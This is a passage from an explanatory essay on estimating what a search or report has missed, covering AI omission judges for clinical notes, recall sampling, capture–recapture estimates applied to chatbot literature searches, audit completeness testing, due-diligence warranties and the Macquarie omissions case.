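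### Facts that survive somewhere else

Both methods missed almost every omission where the note still mentioned the fact elsewhere. The team had created 57 such notes by removing the main statement of a fact but leaving a second one. For example, the examination section might no longer record a finding that the doctor's conclusions still mention. The four-step system flagged none of these notes and the single prompt flagged four.

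It is debatable whether this is a failure, because the note still contains the fact. Fox and colleagues point out that in 55 of 61 such cases the surviving statement was under a different heading, so a doctor who looked in the expected place would not find it. In 37 of the 61 it was in the section on assessment and plans, where someone who read the whole note would probably see it. Similarly, if the report on the manufacturer mentioned the customer's right to cancel only in a footnote about delivery dates, a buyer who read the section on customers could miss it.

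Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. That might catch misplaced facts, but they have not tried it.

### How far to trust these results

Fox is affiliated with Composo, a company that builds tools for evaluating AI systems, and the team did the study there. The team also designed the four-step system. However, they published unflattering results for a judge that Composo uses in its work, which scored 0.518 on omissions. They also released the notes, prompts and judgements so that others can repeat the tests.

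A more serious worry is that the benchmark and the four-step system both start by listing the facts in a transcript, partly with the same models. The system might do well because it resembles the test. In reply, the team points out that a simpler method with different prompts, which also listed facts, scored 0.801 on the notes they had held back. They also had a physician judge ten notes on which the four-step system and the best simple judge disagreed. The physician sided with the system all ten times without knowing which judge had given which answer, but the physician was Fox, who had designed the study. Another clinician, who was not involved in the study, tested only the scale for grading how serious a fact was.

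The team also tested the judges on 261 notes from commercial scribes, 87 of which had a confirmed omission. The four-step system flagged 51.7% of those 87, but also 22.4% of the notes in which earlier checks had found nothing. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may have been real omissions that the earlier checks missed. After the team adjusted the single prompt's threshold, it caught 32.2% with a false-alarm rate of 5.2%, compared with 29.9% and 9.8% for the best simple judge. This improvement is useful but much less striking than the one on the constructed notes.

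The four-step system flagged 45 of the 87 real notes that had a confirmed omission. In 34 of those 45, it named the same fact as the earlier check, which is the most encouraging result on the real notes. The figure of 34 is approximate because the team matched the facts by their wording.

### From one transcript to a whole literature

Enumerate-then-check suits a consultation because everything the note should contain is in one transcript, which a model can read in full. In a blind test, the fact-listing system recovered 646 of the 650 facts that people had listed for the same consultations, not counting three lists that failed an earlier check. The system's list is therefore close to a coverage certificate, at least for what was said during the consultation.

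The manufacturer's 5,000 documents are a harder case, mainly because they contain so many facts. At 39 facts per document, the list would contain 195,000, and a report of 40 claims would rightly omit nearly all of them. The check would be useful only if the system could identify which omitted facts were critical. Cost is a smaller problem. If checking each document cost $0.45, the same as checking one note, the total would be $2,250, which is little for someone buying a company.

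Grading the importance of facts was difficult even for consultations. Without written rules, two leading models agreed only slightly more often than chance. Agreement improved a lot when the team gave models a written scale. When the team loosened the rule to also flag notes that lacked only a supporting fact, the rule flagged 35.7% of the complete notes.

Consultations are at least similar enough for one scale to cover many of them. The customer's letter is critical only because another document shows that this customer provides half the manufacturer's revenue. A system that graded each document's facts separately would have no basis for grading the letter as critical. It would need to combine facts from different documents before grading their importance, and Fox and colleagues did not test anything like that.

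To list what the sources contain, the checker of a literature review must first find the relevant studies, because nobody can hand over the whole literature the way the seller hands over 5,000 documents. This requires a new search, which can lose documents in the same four ways as the original search.

Suppose the new search finds a share r of the studies that the report missed, and the check then recognises a share d of those as absent. The share of missing studies that the checker discovers is

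r × d

If the search finds 40% of the omitted items (r) and the checker flags 95% of those (d), the checker discovers 38% of all the omitted items. Better checking could raise that to 40% at most, while a better search could raise it much further.

The value of r may also be well below the new search's overall recall, because studies that one search misses are often hard for other searches to find, like the Cochrane studies that none of the chatbots cited. Asking the same assistant again is only a limited safeguard against omissions. When Chen and colleagues pooled ten attempts by the same model to list the words with a given meaning, the combined list contained at most 55% of the words in WordNet's set.

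## Can the amount missing be estimated from a sample or a second search?

A checker who cannot read everything may still be able to estimate how much is missing. Searchers usually have an impression of how much they have missed, but it can be badly wrong. Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, studied two lawyers defending a company in a large lawsuit. An IBM system called STAIRS held just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, and could search their full text.

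The two lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case turned them into queries. The lawyer who made each request graded the retrieved documents as vital, satisfactory, marginally relevant or irrelevant, and could ask for more searches as often as necessary. Both lawyers had said that they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents to defend the case. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had reached that level.

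Blair and Maron then scored 40 of the requests and used the other 11 to check their method. On average, 79% of the retrieved documents were relevant, but the searches had found only 20% of the relevant documents. One search found just 2.8% of the relevant documents, although every document it retrieved was relevant.

The lawyers had seen only what the searches retrieved, and most of it was relevant. Blair and Maron tested whether this high precision had made the lawyers too easily satisfied. Precision was 85.4% on the requests that satisfied a lawyer at the first attempt, somewhat higher than the overall average, but the difference could have been chance. When the lawyers ran the searches themselves on five requests, their average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, but this difference could also have been chance.

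Blair and Maron blamed the low recall on the assumption that a searcher can foresee the exact words in a useful document. The phrase "free to source elsewhere" in the letter would have been just as hard to foresee. Newer search tools depend less on exact words, so we can't infer from the 20% figure how much an AI research assistant would find today. But the lawyers' misjudgment of how much they had found had little to do with the software, and a reader of an AI-written report could easily make the same mistake.

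To measure recall, Blair and Maron had to know how many relevant documents the searches had missed. They took random samples from the documents the searches had not retrieved and had the lawyers grade them. The lawyers did not know that these documents came from the samples.

### Sampling the discard pile

Suppose an assistant finds 100 relevant documents and sets 10,000 aside. A checker draws 300 of the 10,000 at random, reads them and finds nothing relevant. This looks reassuring, but the pile could still hold 98 relevant documents. Each of them would have a 97% chance of staying out of the sample, and the chance that all 98 did so is about

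0.97⁹⁸ ≈ 0.05

A pile with 98 relevant documents would therefore produce this clean result about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence, the checker can rule out more than about 98 relevant documents in the pile, but not fewer. If 98 remain, recall is 100/198, or about 51%, so the assistant could have missed nearly half of the relevant documents despite the clean sample. As a rule of thumb, when a random sample of n documents contains nothing relevant, up to 3/n of the pile could still be relevant, which is 1% for a sample of 300.

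The sample has to grow quickly as the number of missing documents falls.

| Relevant documents in the pile of 10,000 | Recall, if the assistant found 100 | Sample needed for a 95% chance of drawing at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 98 | 51% | 300 |
| 50 | 67% | about 580 |
| 10 | 91% | about 2,590 |
| 1 | 99% | 9,500 |

The last row describes the buyer's problem. A checker has to draw 95% of the documents to have a 95% chance of finding one particular document. The report on the manufacturer left 4,960 documents uncited, so a random sample of 300 would have only a 6% chance of including the customer's letter. For a 95% chance, the buyer would have to read 4,712.

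A sample that does contain something relevant is more useful, because it proves that the report has a gap and may supply the missing document. It still gives only a loose estimate of the total. If three of the 300 documents were relevant, the best estimate would be 100 relevant documents in the whole pile and a recall of 50%. At 95% confidence, the pile could hold between about 20 and 290 relevant documents, so recall could be anywhere from 26% to 83%.

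For most of Blair and Maron's requests, fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant, so sampling the whole collection would have taken too much reading. They sampled only the parts they expected to be rich in relevant documents. This found more relevant documents for the same effort, but it couldn't show how many were in the other parts. Their recall figures are therefore maximums, and the true average may have been below 20%.

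Tests of technology-assisted review, a method of screening large collections of documents for lawsuits, criminal investigations and systematic reviews, also show how much work sampling takes. A person labels documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from the labels and suggests the documents most likely to be relevant. This continues until someone decides to stop. *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (Bron, van der Heijden and colleagues, 2024) compared rules for when to stop on 94 collections whose correct labels were already known. Each rule was run 30 times per collection, from different starting documents.

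One of these rules switches to random sampling late in the process and stops only when a statistical test indicates that recall is unlikely to be below 95%. Recall reached 95% in practically every run, but the reviewer would have read 82% of the documents on average before stopping, so the rule saved little reading.

### Tests with known items

A checker can also hold back some documents already known to be relevant and see whether the search finds them. This takes much less reading, because nobody has to look through the pile for relevant documents.

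*An alternative to the hand searching gold standard* describes a large test of this kind, using 2,014 trials that 105 reviews had included. Three search filters, which are ready-made queries for picking out a particular type of study, retrieved 98%, 94% and 91% of the 1,456 trials that were in MEDLINE. Although the best filter retrieved 98% overall, it missed ten trials in one review. The percentages also exclude the 558 trials that were not in MEDLINE. With those included, the best filter retrieved about 71%.

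A known-item test can also show how to improve a search. *Improving search efficiency for systematic reviews of diagnostic test accuracy* tested searches of MEDLINE and Embase against 302 papers from published reviews, and the searches missed 46. Of these, 24 were in the reference lists of other included papers, so checking those lists would have recovered about half. Twelve of the remaining 22 were abstracts that neither database covered, so no change of search terms would have found them there.

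If the test items are a random sample of the relevant documents, the checker can also use the result to estimate recall. A search with recall R finds all k test items with a probability of about Rᵏ. A search with 74% recall would find all ten test items only about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰), so a search that finds all ten has probably found at least 74% of the relevant documents. To show in the same way that recall is at least 95%, the checker would need 59 test items and no misses.

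In one stopping rule that Bron and colleagues tested, the reviewer reads documents at random until ten relevant ones have turned up. The search then starts again without any knowledge of those ten, and stops once it has found them all. In theory, recall should then average 10/11, or 91%, and should reach 95% in about 40% of runs, because the chance that all ten turn up before recall reaches 95% is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. In the simulations, recall averaged 92% and reached 95% in 48% of runs.

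The theory works this well only because the ten items were a random sample, and a random sample takes effort to obtain. If 41 of the manufacturer's 5,000 documents are relevant, a checker would have to read about 1,200 at random to find ten of them. Using relevant documents that somebody already knows about is much easier, but those tend to be the ones that are easy to find. Test items from published reviews have a similar bias, because they include only studies that the reviewers found.

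The chatbots that searched for Cochrane's studies were better at finding large trials. A doctor who tested them with ten famous trials, most of which would be large, would probably overestimate their recall. At Johns Hopkins, testing whether a search could find the 1978 study of inhaled hexamethonium again would not have shown whether the search covered the 1950s.

A checker could instead deliberately choose items that are hard to find. For the manufacturer, these might include a scanned letter, an amendment agreed by email, and a contract that calls the customer by a former name. The score would then probably understate recall, but each failure would point to a kind of document that the search has trouble finding. The checker must also keep the items secret from the assistant, because it will find them if it has been given them as examples of what to look for.

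### Estimating the total from two searches

We can also estimate how many relevant documents exist from the overlap between two searches, without a random sample or any documents known in advance. The method is called capture–recapture because ecologists use it to count animals. Petersen devised it in 1896 to estimate how many fish were migrating into the Limfjord, a Danish waterway, and Lincoln reinvented it in 1930 for waterfowl.

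Suppose there are N relevant documents. One search finds n₁ of them, another finds n₂, and m documents turn up in both. Assume that the second search is equally likely to find a document whether or not the first one found it. Then the share it finds of the first search's documents should be about the same as the share it finds of all the relevant documents:

m/n₁ = n₂/N

Rearranging this gives

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

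For example, if one search finds 60 documents, another finds 50, and they have 30 in common, the estimated total is 60 × 50 / 30 = 100. The searches have found 80 different documents between them, so they have probably missed about 20.

Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996), in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*, applied the formula to a search for randomised trials in the journal *Diabetic Medicine*. Some of the team searched MEDLINE, and others searched the journal by hand. An abstract of the same work, *Using the capture-recapture technique in systematic literature searches*, gives the counts. Both searches found the same 115 trials, MEDLINE alone found another 35, and the hand search alone found another 8. The formula gives a total of 150 × 123 / 115, or about 160 trials. The two searches together found 158, so they missed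 about two.

The method suits this case unusually well because the two searches missed trials for different reasons. The people searching by hand overlooked some through human error, while the MEDLINE search missed those that were poorly indexed or whose abstracts didn't describe the study design. The hand searchers had no particular reason to overlook the same trials that were badly indexed.

Webster and Kemp (2013), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, point out that the simple formula gives absurd answers in extreme cases. If every document in one search also appears in the other, it implies that nothing is missing. If the two have nothing in common, it implies an infinite number of documents. When both searches try to find everything, Webster and Kemp recommend estimating the number missed as

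(n₁ − m + 1)(n₂ − m + 1) / m

One test of this method used a medical review in which two authors had screened the same 8,000 or so papers. One author selected 177 papers, the other selected 265, and they agreed on 171. The formula gives 7 × 95 / 171, or about 3.9 missed papers, with a standard deviation of 2.5. The authors had found 271 papers between them, so this would mean they had missed very few.

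The estimate is low because the second author found 171 of the first author's 177 papers, or 97%. But the first author missed 94 papers that the second found. If the first author picked mostly obvious papers, the 97% would be a poor guide to how many less obvious ones both missed. The estimate also covers only the 8,000 papers they screened, so it doesn't include relevant papers outside that set.

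The estimate is very uncertain when the overlap is small. Webster and Kemp give an example from epidemiology in which two lists contain 21 and 19 women, with one woman on both. The estimated total is 219, 399 or 438, depending on the version of the formula.

### Three chatbots and a known total

These examples can't show whether the estimates were right, because nobody knew the true totals. The experiment with Cochrane's reviews provides a test, since its reference lists contained 442 studies. Liu and colleagues did not make the following calculation, but it uses their published counts. Over all its answers, Claude cited 236 of the 442 studies and ChatGPT cited 303, with 212 in common. The estimated total is therefore

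236 × 303 / 212 ≈ 337

Claude and ChatGPT together cited 327 different studies, which was 74% of those there were to find, and missed 115. The formula gives a total of only about 337, which would mean they had found 97% and missed about ten.

The error comes from assuming that the two searches find studies independently. ChatGPT cited 90% of the studies that Claude had cited but only 44% of those that Claude had missed, and the formula applies the 90% to every study.

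The two chatbots probably found and missed the same studies partly because both find large trials more easily. This alone can make the estimate far too low, even if neither search influences the other. Suppose there are 100 large trials, which each search has a 90% chance of finding, and 100 small ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. Each search finds about 100 trials. About 81 large trials and one small one turn up in both, so the estimated total is 100 × 100 / 82, or about 122, instead of 200. Together the searches find about 118 trials, which is 97% of the estimated total but 59% of the actual total.

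Trial size is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the chatbots. The counts combine 20 medical questions, some of which may have been easier for both. The chatbots may also have relied on the same web pages. Claude referred to a Cochrane review in 66 of its 240 answers, although it was told to use only primary studies. Liu and colleagues found no such references in ChatGPT's answers, but they could see only the final answers, not the searches behind them.

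People who count homicides face the same problem. Lum and Ball (2015) explain in *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence* that lists of victims tend to be incomplete and to emphasise the same sort of person. A well-known victim killed in a city, in daylight and in front of witnesses, is likely to be on several lists. Two lists can therefore agree closely and still omit most of the less visible killings.

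Dependence can also make the estimate too high. Suppose one of the buyer's lawyers searches mostly contracts and another searches mostly emails. They will find few of the same documents, and because the overlap is small, the formula will estimate that many more remain. Spoor and colleagues note that positive dependence between two sources makes the estimate too low and negative dependence makes it too high. Two chatbots that search the same web with similar methods are much more likely to produce an estimate that is too low.

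A third search allows an estimate that takes some account of these differences. A formula by the statistician Chao uses the number of documents that exactly one search found (f₁) and the number that exactly two found (f₂). The estimated number that no search found (f₀) is

f₀ = f₁² / (2f₂)

If many documents have turned up once and few twice, many more have probably not turned up at all. The formula comes from assuming that each document turns up λ times on average and that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. With N documents, f₀ is Ne^(−λ), f₁ is Nλe^(−λ), and f₂ is Nλ²e^(−λ)/2. Putting f₁ and f₂ into the formula gives Ne^(−λ), which is f₀.

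If some documents are harder to find than others, the hard ones add a lot to f₀ but very little to f₁ or f₂. The true number of missing documents is then larger than the formula's estimate, so Bron and colleagues describe the estimate as a lower bound.

With Gemini as the third search, 105 of Cochrane's studies were cited by only one chatbot, 116 by exactly two, and 107 by all three. Chao's formula gives 105² / 232, or about 48 missing studies. Adding these to the 328 cited studies gives an estimated total of 376. This is closer to Cochrane's 442 than the two-search estimate of 337, but it implies that the chatbots found 87% of the studies, when they actually found 74%. The Poisson assumption, which treats citations as rare events, also fits poorly because ChatGPT cited 69% of the studies. The estimate of 376 is therefore only a rough guide, not a guaranteed minimum.

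### Estimates from real reviews

Reviewers have used capture–recapture in several fields, and the estimates are often encouraging. *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews in surgery* describes a review of how to measure the quality of trauma care. The review included 40 articles, and the method suggested that it had missed three (confidence interval zero to six). As the chatbots' results show, a small estimate can mean either that little is missing or that the searches tended to miss the same things.

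The choice of statistical model can also change the answer a lot. With three or more sources, statisticians can add terms to the model for dependence between particular sources, but they have to choose which ones. *Boosting qualifies capture-recapture methods for estimating the comprehensiveness of literature searches for systematic reviews* (2011) compares models chosen by researchers with models selected by a program, using the same search results. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* reports the estimates for two reviews.

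| Review | Missing articles, model chosen by hand (95% interval) | Missing articles, model chosen by a program (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing blockage of bile-duct stents | 82 (52–128) | 127 (86–186) |
| Iron overload in sickle cell disease | 140 (116–168) | 188 (159–223) |

In the second review, each estimate falls outside the other's interval. The intervals allow for chance but not for the possibility that the model is wrong, so they make the answer look more certain than it is.

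Capture–recapture also overlooks studies that no search could find. Bennett, Latham and colleagues reviewed trials of strength training for older people, using databases, experts and a hand search. Capture–recapture gave an estimate of three missed studies. Another method, trim and fill, looks for a lopsided pattern in the published results, such as a shortage of small trials with disappointing outcomes, and it gave an estimate of 16. Bennett and colleagues considered the various methods broadly consistent, and a lopsided pattern can have causes other than missing studies. But the two methods also estimate different things. A trial that nobody published can't turn up in either of two literature searches, so it hardly affects their overlap.

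Capture–recapture is probably more useful when the searches work in different ways. Lau and Golder did not use it when they compared Elicit with traditional searching, but their counts can illustrate it. The original reviews had 195 studies and Elicit found 81 eligible ones, with 70 in common. The formula gives a total of about 226, 20 more than the two approaches found together. The original searches would then have had a recall of about 86%, compared with Lau and Golder's figure of 94.5%. Even 86% is probably too high if Elicit and the original reviewers both tended to miss obscure studies.

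### When an estimate decides when to stop

Kastner, Straus and Goldsmith (2007) wrote in *Estimating the Horizon of Articles to Decide When to Stop Searching in Systematic Reviews* that reviewers had no rational rule for when to stop searching, and tested capture–recapture as one. Kastner, Straus and colleagues (2009) estimated that there were 49 articles to find at the full-text stage of a review, and that four databases had provided 81% of the known ones. They thought the technique could show how close a search was to completion, but that more studies were needed to judge it as a stopping rule.

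Bron and colleagues have since run a much larger test, in which they replaced the single program in technology-assisted review with a committee of five. Four learned from the reviewer's labels in different ways, and the fifth proposed documents at random. Each kept its own list of the relevant documents it found, so Chao's formula could estimate the total number of relevant documents from the overlap between the lists.

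In one run, the collection held 2,481 documents, 120 of them relevant. After 500 decisions, the committee had found 92 relevant documents. Of these, 40 had been found by exactly one member and 33 by exactly two. The formula therefore estimated the total number of relevant documents as 92 + 40²/66, or about 116, close to the actual 120. The 95% confidence interval ran from 103 to 145.

The reviewer could stop when the number found reached 95% of the estimated total. A more cautious rule used the upper end of the confidence interval as the total. The table compares both rules with some of the others that Bron and colleagues tested.

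| Stopping rule | Documents read | Average recall | Runs with at least 95% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chao's estimate | 23% | 84% | 10% |
| Upper end of Chao's interval | 40% | 96% | 70% |
| Search finds ten known items again | 38% | 92% | 48% |
| 200 irrelevant documents in a row | 41% | 98% | 89% |
| Half of the collection read | 53% | 99% | 95% |
| Random sampling with a statistical test | 82% | 100% | 100% |

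A reviewer who trusted Chao's estimate would usually have stopped too early. The four members that learned from labels used different algorithms, but they worked from the same word counts and the same person's labels, so they probably tended to find the same documents first. The cautious version did much better, and when it missed the target it was often close. It was still less reliable than stopping after 200 irrelevant documents in a row, which took almost the same amount of reading. Bron and colleagues mention earlier studies in which such simple rules often performed poorly, so the rule's success here may depend on the collections.

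All these recall figures concern a fixed collection of documents already gathered. If an important paper was never collected, the committee could have found every relevant document in the collection and still missed that paper.

The easiest second search is to ask the same assistant again. Liu and colleagues' figures for average recall and for the overlap between repeated answers are enough to estimate roughly what would happen.

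| Chatbot | Studies found by two answers together | Share found, according to the two-search formula |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 70% | 99% |
| Claude | 46% | 94% |
| Gemini | 22% | 92% |

The calculation treats averages over 20 questions as if they described a single question, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the pattern is clear enough. Two answers from Gemini would have appeared to find nearly all the studies while missing more than three-quarters of them.

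A large estimate is easier to trust than a small one, because searches by similar assistants nearly always lean towards the same documents, which makes the formula underestimate what is missing. If two such searches find few of the same documents and the estimate is that half are missing, the true share is probably at least that high, and the overseer has good reason to keep searching. If the estimate is that almost nothing is missing, the overseer needs a reason to think the two searches would have missed different documents before relying on it. For the manufacturer, a second search could look for every document about each of the highest-paying customers, instead of using another set of words for "termination". Its overlap with the first search would be more informative, and it might also find the letter.

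## How do auditors and due-diligence teams look for what is missing?

A second search is most informative when it uses different clues from the first. Financial auditors routinely work this way because company accounts can be misleading in what they omit as well as what they include.

### Two directions of testing

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of listed companies. Auditors use the term "assertions" for the claims that managers make about the figures when they publish accounts. Two of the assertions in *AS 1105*, the PCAOB's standard on audit evidence, are existence and completeness. Existence means that the assets and liabilities are real and that the recorded transactions happened. Completeness means that the accounts include everything they should.

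To test existence, an auditor starts in the ledger, where the company records its transactions. The auditor picks, say, a $40,000 purchase and asks for the invoice. If nobody can produce one, the purchase may be fictitious. To test completeness, the auditor starts with an invoice or delivery note and looks for the matching entry in the ledger.

Both tests compare the same two documents, but a test that starts in the ledger can't find a purchase that was never recorded there. Fieldguide, a company that sells audit software, explains that an unrecorded item leaves nothing in the books to test. The same applies to a stock count. According to study notes from Masomo Msingi, auditors test completeness by going from the shelves to the records, and existence by going from the records to the shelves.

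Checking a claim against its cited source is an existence test, like tracing a ledger entry to its invoice. The buyer who follows all 40 citations in the report on the manufacturer does this 40 times. The PCAOB treats the direction of a test as part of what makes the evidence relevant, so even a thousand successful checks of recorded debts would not be relevant evidence about unrecorded ones.

Accountants enter every transaction twice, for instance as an expense and as a debt to a supplier. If a company leaves out the whole transaction, both entries are missing and the books still balance. An auditor who finds an unrecorded debt has therefore usually found an unrecorded expense as well.

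ISCA, the Singapore accountants' body, points out in *Accounts Payable* that picking the suppliers with the largest balances from the company's own list may not address the risk of omitted invoices. If the company left out a supplier's invoices, that supplier may be at the bottom of the list with a balance of zero. The exam notes in aCOWtancy's *Payables* therefore tell students to include suppliers with zero or negative balances in the sample, and to check that all the regular suppliers are on the list.

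### Payments after the year-end

Auditors commonly test completeness by looking for unrecorded liabilities, which are debts the company owed at year-end but left out of its accounts. Ciferi, a reference site for auditors, suggests taking every payment above a certain size from the first four to six weeks of the new year. The auditor finds the invoice behind each payment, confirms when the supplier did the work or delivered the goods, and checks whether the company recorded the debt at year-end.

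Suppose the manufacturer's year ends on 31 December, and the auditor finds three large payments in January.

| Payment in January | When the supplier did the work | On the year-end list of debts? | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 to a haulage firm | December | Yes | Correctly recorded |
| $75,000 to an advertising agency | January | No | Correctly left out, as a cost of the new year |
| $90,000 to a repair contractor | December | No | Unrecorded liability |

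The contractor finished repairing the machine on 15 December, so the manufacturer already owed the $90,000 at year-end. Its accounts understate its debts and overstate its profit before tax by that amount. The invoice has a January date, so a clerk could easily have taken it for a cost of the new year.

The test works because it starts from records that whoever prepared the accounts did not select. A manager decided which debts to put on the year-end list, but the contractor still wanted the money and the bank recorded the payment. The test therefore works whether the manager forgot the bill or hid it.

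This advantage depends on where the auditor gets the bank's records. The PCAOB considers evidence more reliable if it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, and if the auditor obtains it directly. When a company passes on an outside record in electronic form, the auditor must find out how the company received and handled it, and must test either whether the company changed it or whether the company's controls over such records work.

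Under the PCAOB's standard, it is not enough for auditors to just ask the company's staff whether anything is missing. The Hopkins review board would not have met this standard, because it relied on what an experienced researcher had submitted.

The test misses a bill that the company still hasn't paid six weeks later, although a statement from the supplier might reveal it. It also misses payments from a bank account that the auditor doesn't know about. And it would not find the promise to the manufacturer's largest customer, because a right to cancel doesn't lead to a payment in January.

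An auditor who tests only the large payments learns little about the small ones. The PCAOB does not allow auditors to project results from specially selected items to the rest. Under XRB's *ISA (NZ) 500*, New Zealand's version of the international standard on audit evidence, the aim is to support "reasonable conclusions", and auditors do not claim to be certain that accounts are complete.

### Searching a company before buying it

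A buyer usually knows less about a company than its auditor does and has less time to learn. The buyer's lawyers and accountants start with a request list, which might include every large customer contract, every lease and every current lawsuit. The seller puts the documents in a data room, now usually a secure website, and the buyer's team reads them and sends further questions.

A request list works a little like a completeness test. The buyer writes it from experience of what such companies normally have, so they will notice if the folder for environmental permits is empty. But the seller chooses what goes into each folder, and the list covers only what the buyer thought to ask for. The buyer can only ask for documents or walk away, whereas a court can order the other side in a lawsuit to hand them over.

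The team also interviews managers, who may know things that nobody wrote down. Specific questions, such as "Can any large customer leave if the company is sold?", work better because managers have to answer them, and a false answer may have legal consequences. A general question, such as "Is there anything else we should know?", is much easier to evade.

Public registers are the closest equivalent to the bank's records. Buyers search them for company filings, ownership of land and patents, court cases, and lenders' claims on the company's assets. Lenders register claims to protect themselves, so a buyer can find a registered claim on a machine even if the seller leaves it out of the data room.

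No register would list the letter to the largest customer. The buyer could learn of it most directly by calling the customer, but sellers often resist such calls until late in the process because they don't want to unsettle their customers. The buyer may then have to rely on the seller's word.

### Making the seller pay for omissions

The purchase agreement can at least make the seller pay for a false assurance. It contains the seller's statements about the company, called representations and warranties. The law firm Hunton explains that if one of them is inaccurate, the seller has breached it, and the agreement sets out what the buyer can recover for the resulting loss.

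One of these warranties covers omissions directly. Goodwin's *Undisclosed Liability Claims Have Doubled Since 2022, Creating New Risks for M&A* (2025) gives a version that favours the buyer. It begins "The Target has no Liabilities other than" and excepts only debts on the latest balance sheet or in a disclosure schedule, a list of exceptions the seller attaches to the agreement. If the seller leaves a debt off both, the statement is false, and the buyer can claim for the debt without having known what to look for.

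Sellers try to narrow this warranty. Goodwin's version for sellers has six exceptions, including debts from ordinary business since the balance sheet and debts too small to have a "Material Adverse Effect", which is a very high threshold. Of the 2024 deals in a study Goodwin cites, 97% had some form of the warranty, and 81% of those versions favoured the buyer.

Even the broad version might not cover the customer's letter, because a customer's freedom to leave is not a debt. Like a request list, a warranty has to name the right subject, so the buyer would need a separate warranty that no major customer has a right to cancel or has indicated that it may leave.

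An indemnity is a promise to reimburse someone for a particular loss. American agreements often use indemnities as the remedy for a false warranty. A buyer can also ask for one to cover a known problem whose cost is uncertain, such as a pollution claim that is still in court.

Warranties give the seller a reason to disclose, but compensation alone may not be enough. Suppose that disclosing the letter would reduce the price by D, that the buyer has a probability q of discovering it after the sale, and that the seller would then have to pay R. On average, the seller gains this much by hiding it:

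D − qR

If D and R are both $10 million and q is 80%, the seller gains $2 million on average. If the agreement limits the seller's liability to $4 million, the gain rises to $6.8 million. Legal costs, reputational damage and fraud penalties make hiding the letter less attractive. Many agreements also remove the limit if the seller committed fraud. Still, warranties are probably better at compensating buyers for omissions than at preventing them.

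### What insurance claims add

Buyers can also insure against false warranties. Americans call this representations and warranties insurance, and Europeans call it warranty and indemnity insurance. Clyde & Co's *W&I Insurance in Germany* (2026) recommends it especially when the seller wants a clean exit and the buyer wants to claim against somebody who can pay.

If an insurer pays in place of the seller, the seller has less reason to reveal known problems. Insurers try to limit this risk by reviewing the buyer's due diligence and usually excluding problems the buyer already knew about. Clyde & Co, a law firm, says that recovery under these policies increasingly depends on the quality of that diligence, so a buyer with a policy still has to search for problems.

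The available claims data come mainly from firms that sell or arrange these policies, which have a commercial interest in showing both that problems are common and that insurance pays. Aon's *2026 Global Transaction Solutions Claims Study Highlights* (2026) reports that about 18% of the broker's North American policies from 2019 to 2023 had led to at least one notice of a claim. About 51% of the claims arrived more than a year after the sale closed, often after the money set aside from the price to pay for claims had gone to the seller.

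Marsh, a competing broker with a similar interest, found much the same delay. Claims Journal (2026) reports that in Marsh's 2025 data, most of the money paid out was, for the first time, for claims that buyers reported more than a year after closing. Claims above $20 million made up fewer than 8% of paid claims but about 43% of the money.

Breaches of warranties on important contracts caused 21% of the losses that insurers had paid on Aon's North American policies since 2019. Aon, the broker, reports in *Claim Frequency and Breach Trends* that most of these payments arose because a major customer left or cut back its business, after warning signs that the seller had not disclosed. Aon acknowledges that this may be surprising, since buyers examine customer relationships closely. It adds that fraud allegations are rare, but that signs of fraud appear most often in these cases.

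Claims over undisclosed liabilities in general have also increased. SRS Acquiom, which helps administer deals after they close, found that these claims made up 24% of more than 460 warranty claims, over twice the level of 2022, according to Goodwin. They took a median of 14 months to resolve, longer than any other type. But a director at SRS Acquiom suggested that buyers short of cash were pursuing claims they would once have ignored, so the increase doesn't prove that sellers are leaving out more.

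None of these figures measures how often due diligence misses something important. A notice of a claim doesn't prove a breach, and many breaches involve wrong figures rather than omissions. Undiscovered omissions don't appear in the data. Some bad surprises don't count either, because an unexpected disappointment after closing is not a breach, as Allen Matkins, another law firm, points out. The data do show that professional searches can miss serious omissions, and that these can take more than a year to surface.

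A warranty also may not protect a buyer that overlooks a document. In the invented example, the seller supplied the letter among the 5,000 documents. European agreements often treat everything fairly disclosed in the data room as an exception to the warranties, so the buyer might have no claim over a letter that its AI research assistant missed. American agreements more often require the seller to list each exception in the disclosure schedule, which would protect the buyer better.

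### Half-truths and silence

Investors who buy shares on a stock exchange can't negotiate warranties, so they depend on securities law. The U.S. Supreme Court clarified the law on omissions in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024).

Macquarie Infrastructure owned a business that stored bulk liquids, including No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulfur. In 2016, the United Nations' shipping agency adopted a rule that would limit sulfur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018, the company announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining. Its share price fell by about 41%.

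Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie, alleging that it had concealed from investors that more than 40% of the business's storage capacity was for No. 6 fuel oil (Paul, Weiss, 2021). Paul, Weiss is the law firm that defended a bank in the case.

The case involved two Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rules. Item 303 requires companies to describe known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results. Rule 10b-5(b), which investors can use to sue for fraud, forbids false statements about important facts, and also forbids leaving out an important fact if the omission makes the "statements made" misleading. Moab argued that breaking Item 303 was enough for a claim under Rule 10b-5(b), even if the omission did not make any particular statement misleading.

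The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, holding that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification. In a pure omission, someone says nothing and the circumstances give the silence no particular meaning. A child who eats a whole cake and tells his parents that he had dessert has told a half-truth, but if he doesn't mention it at all, that is a pure omission.

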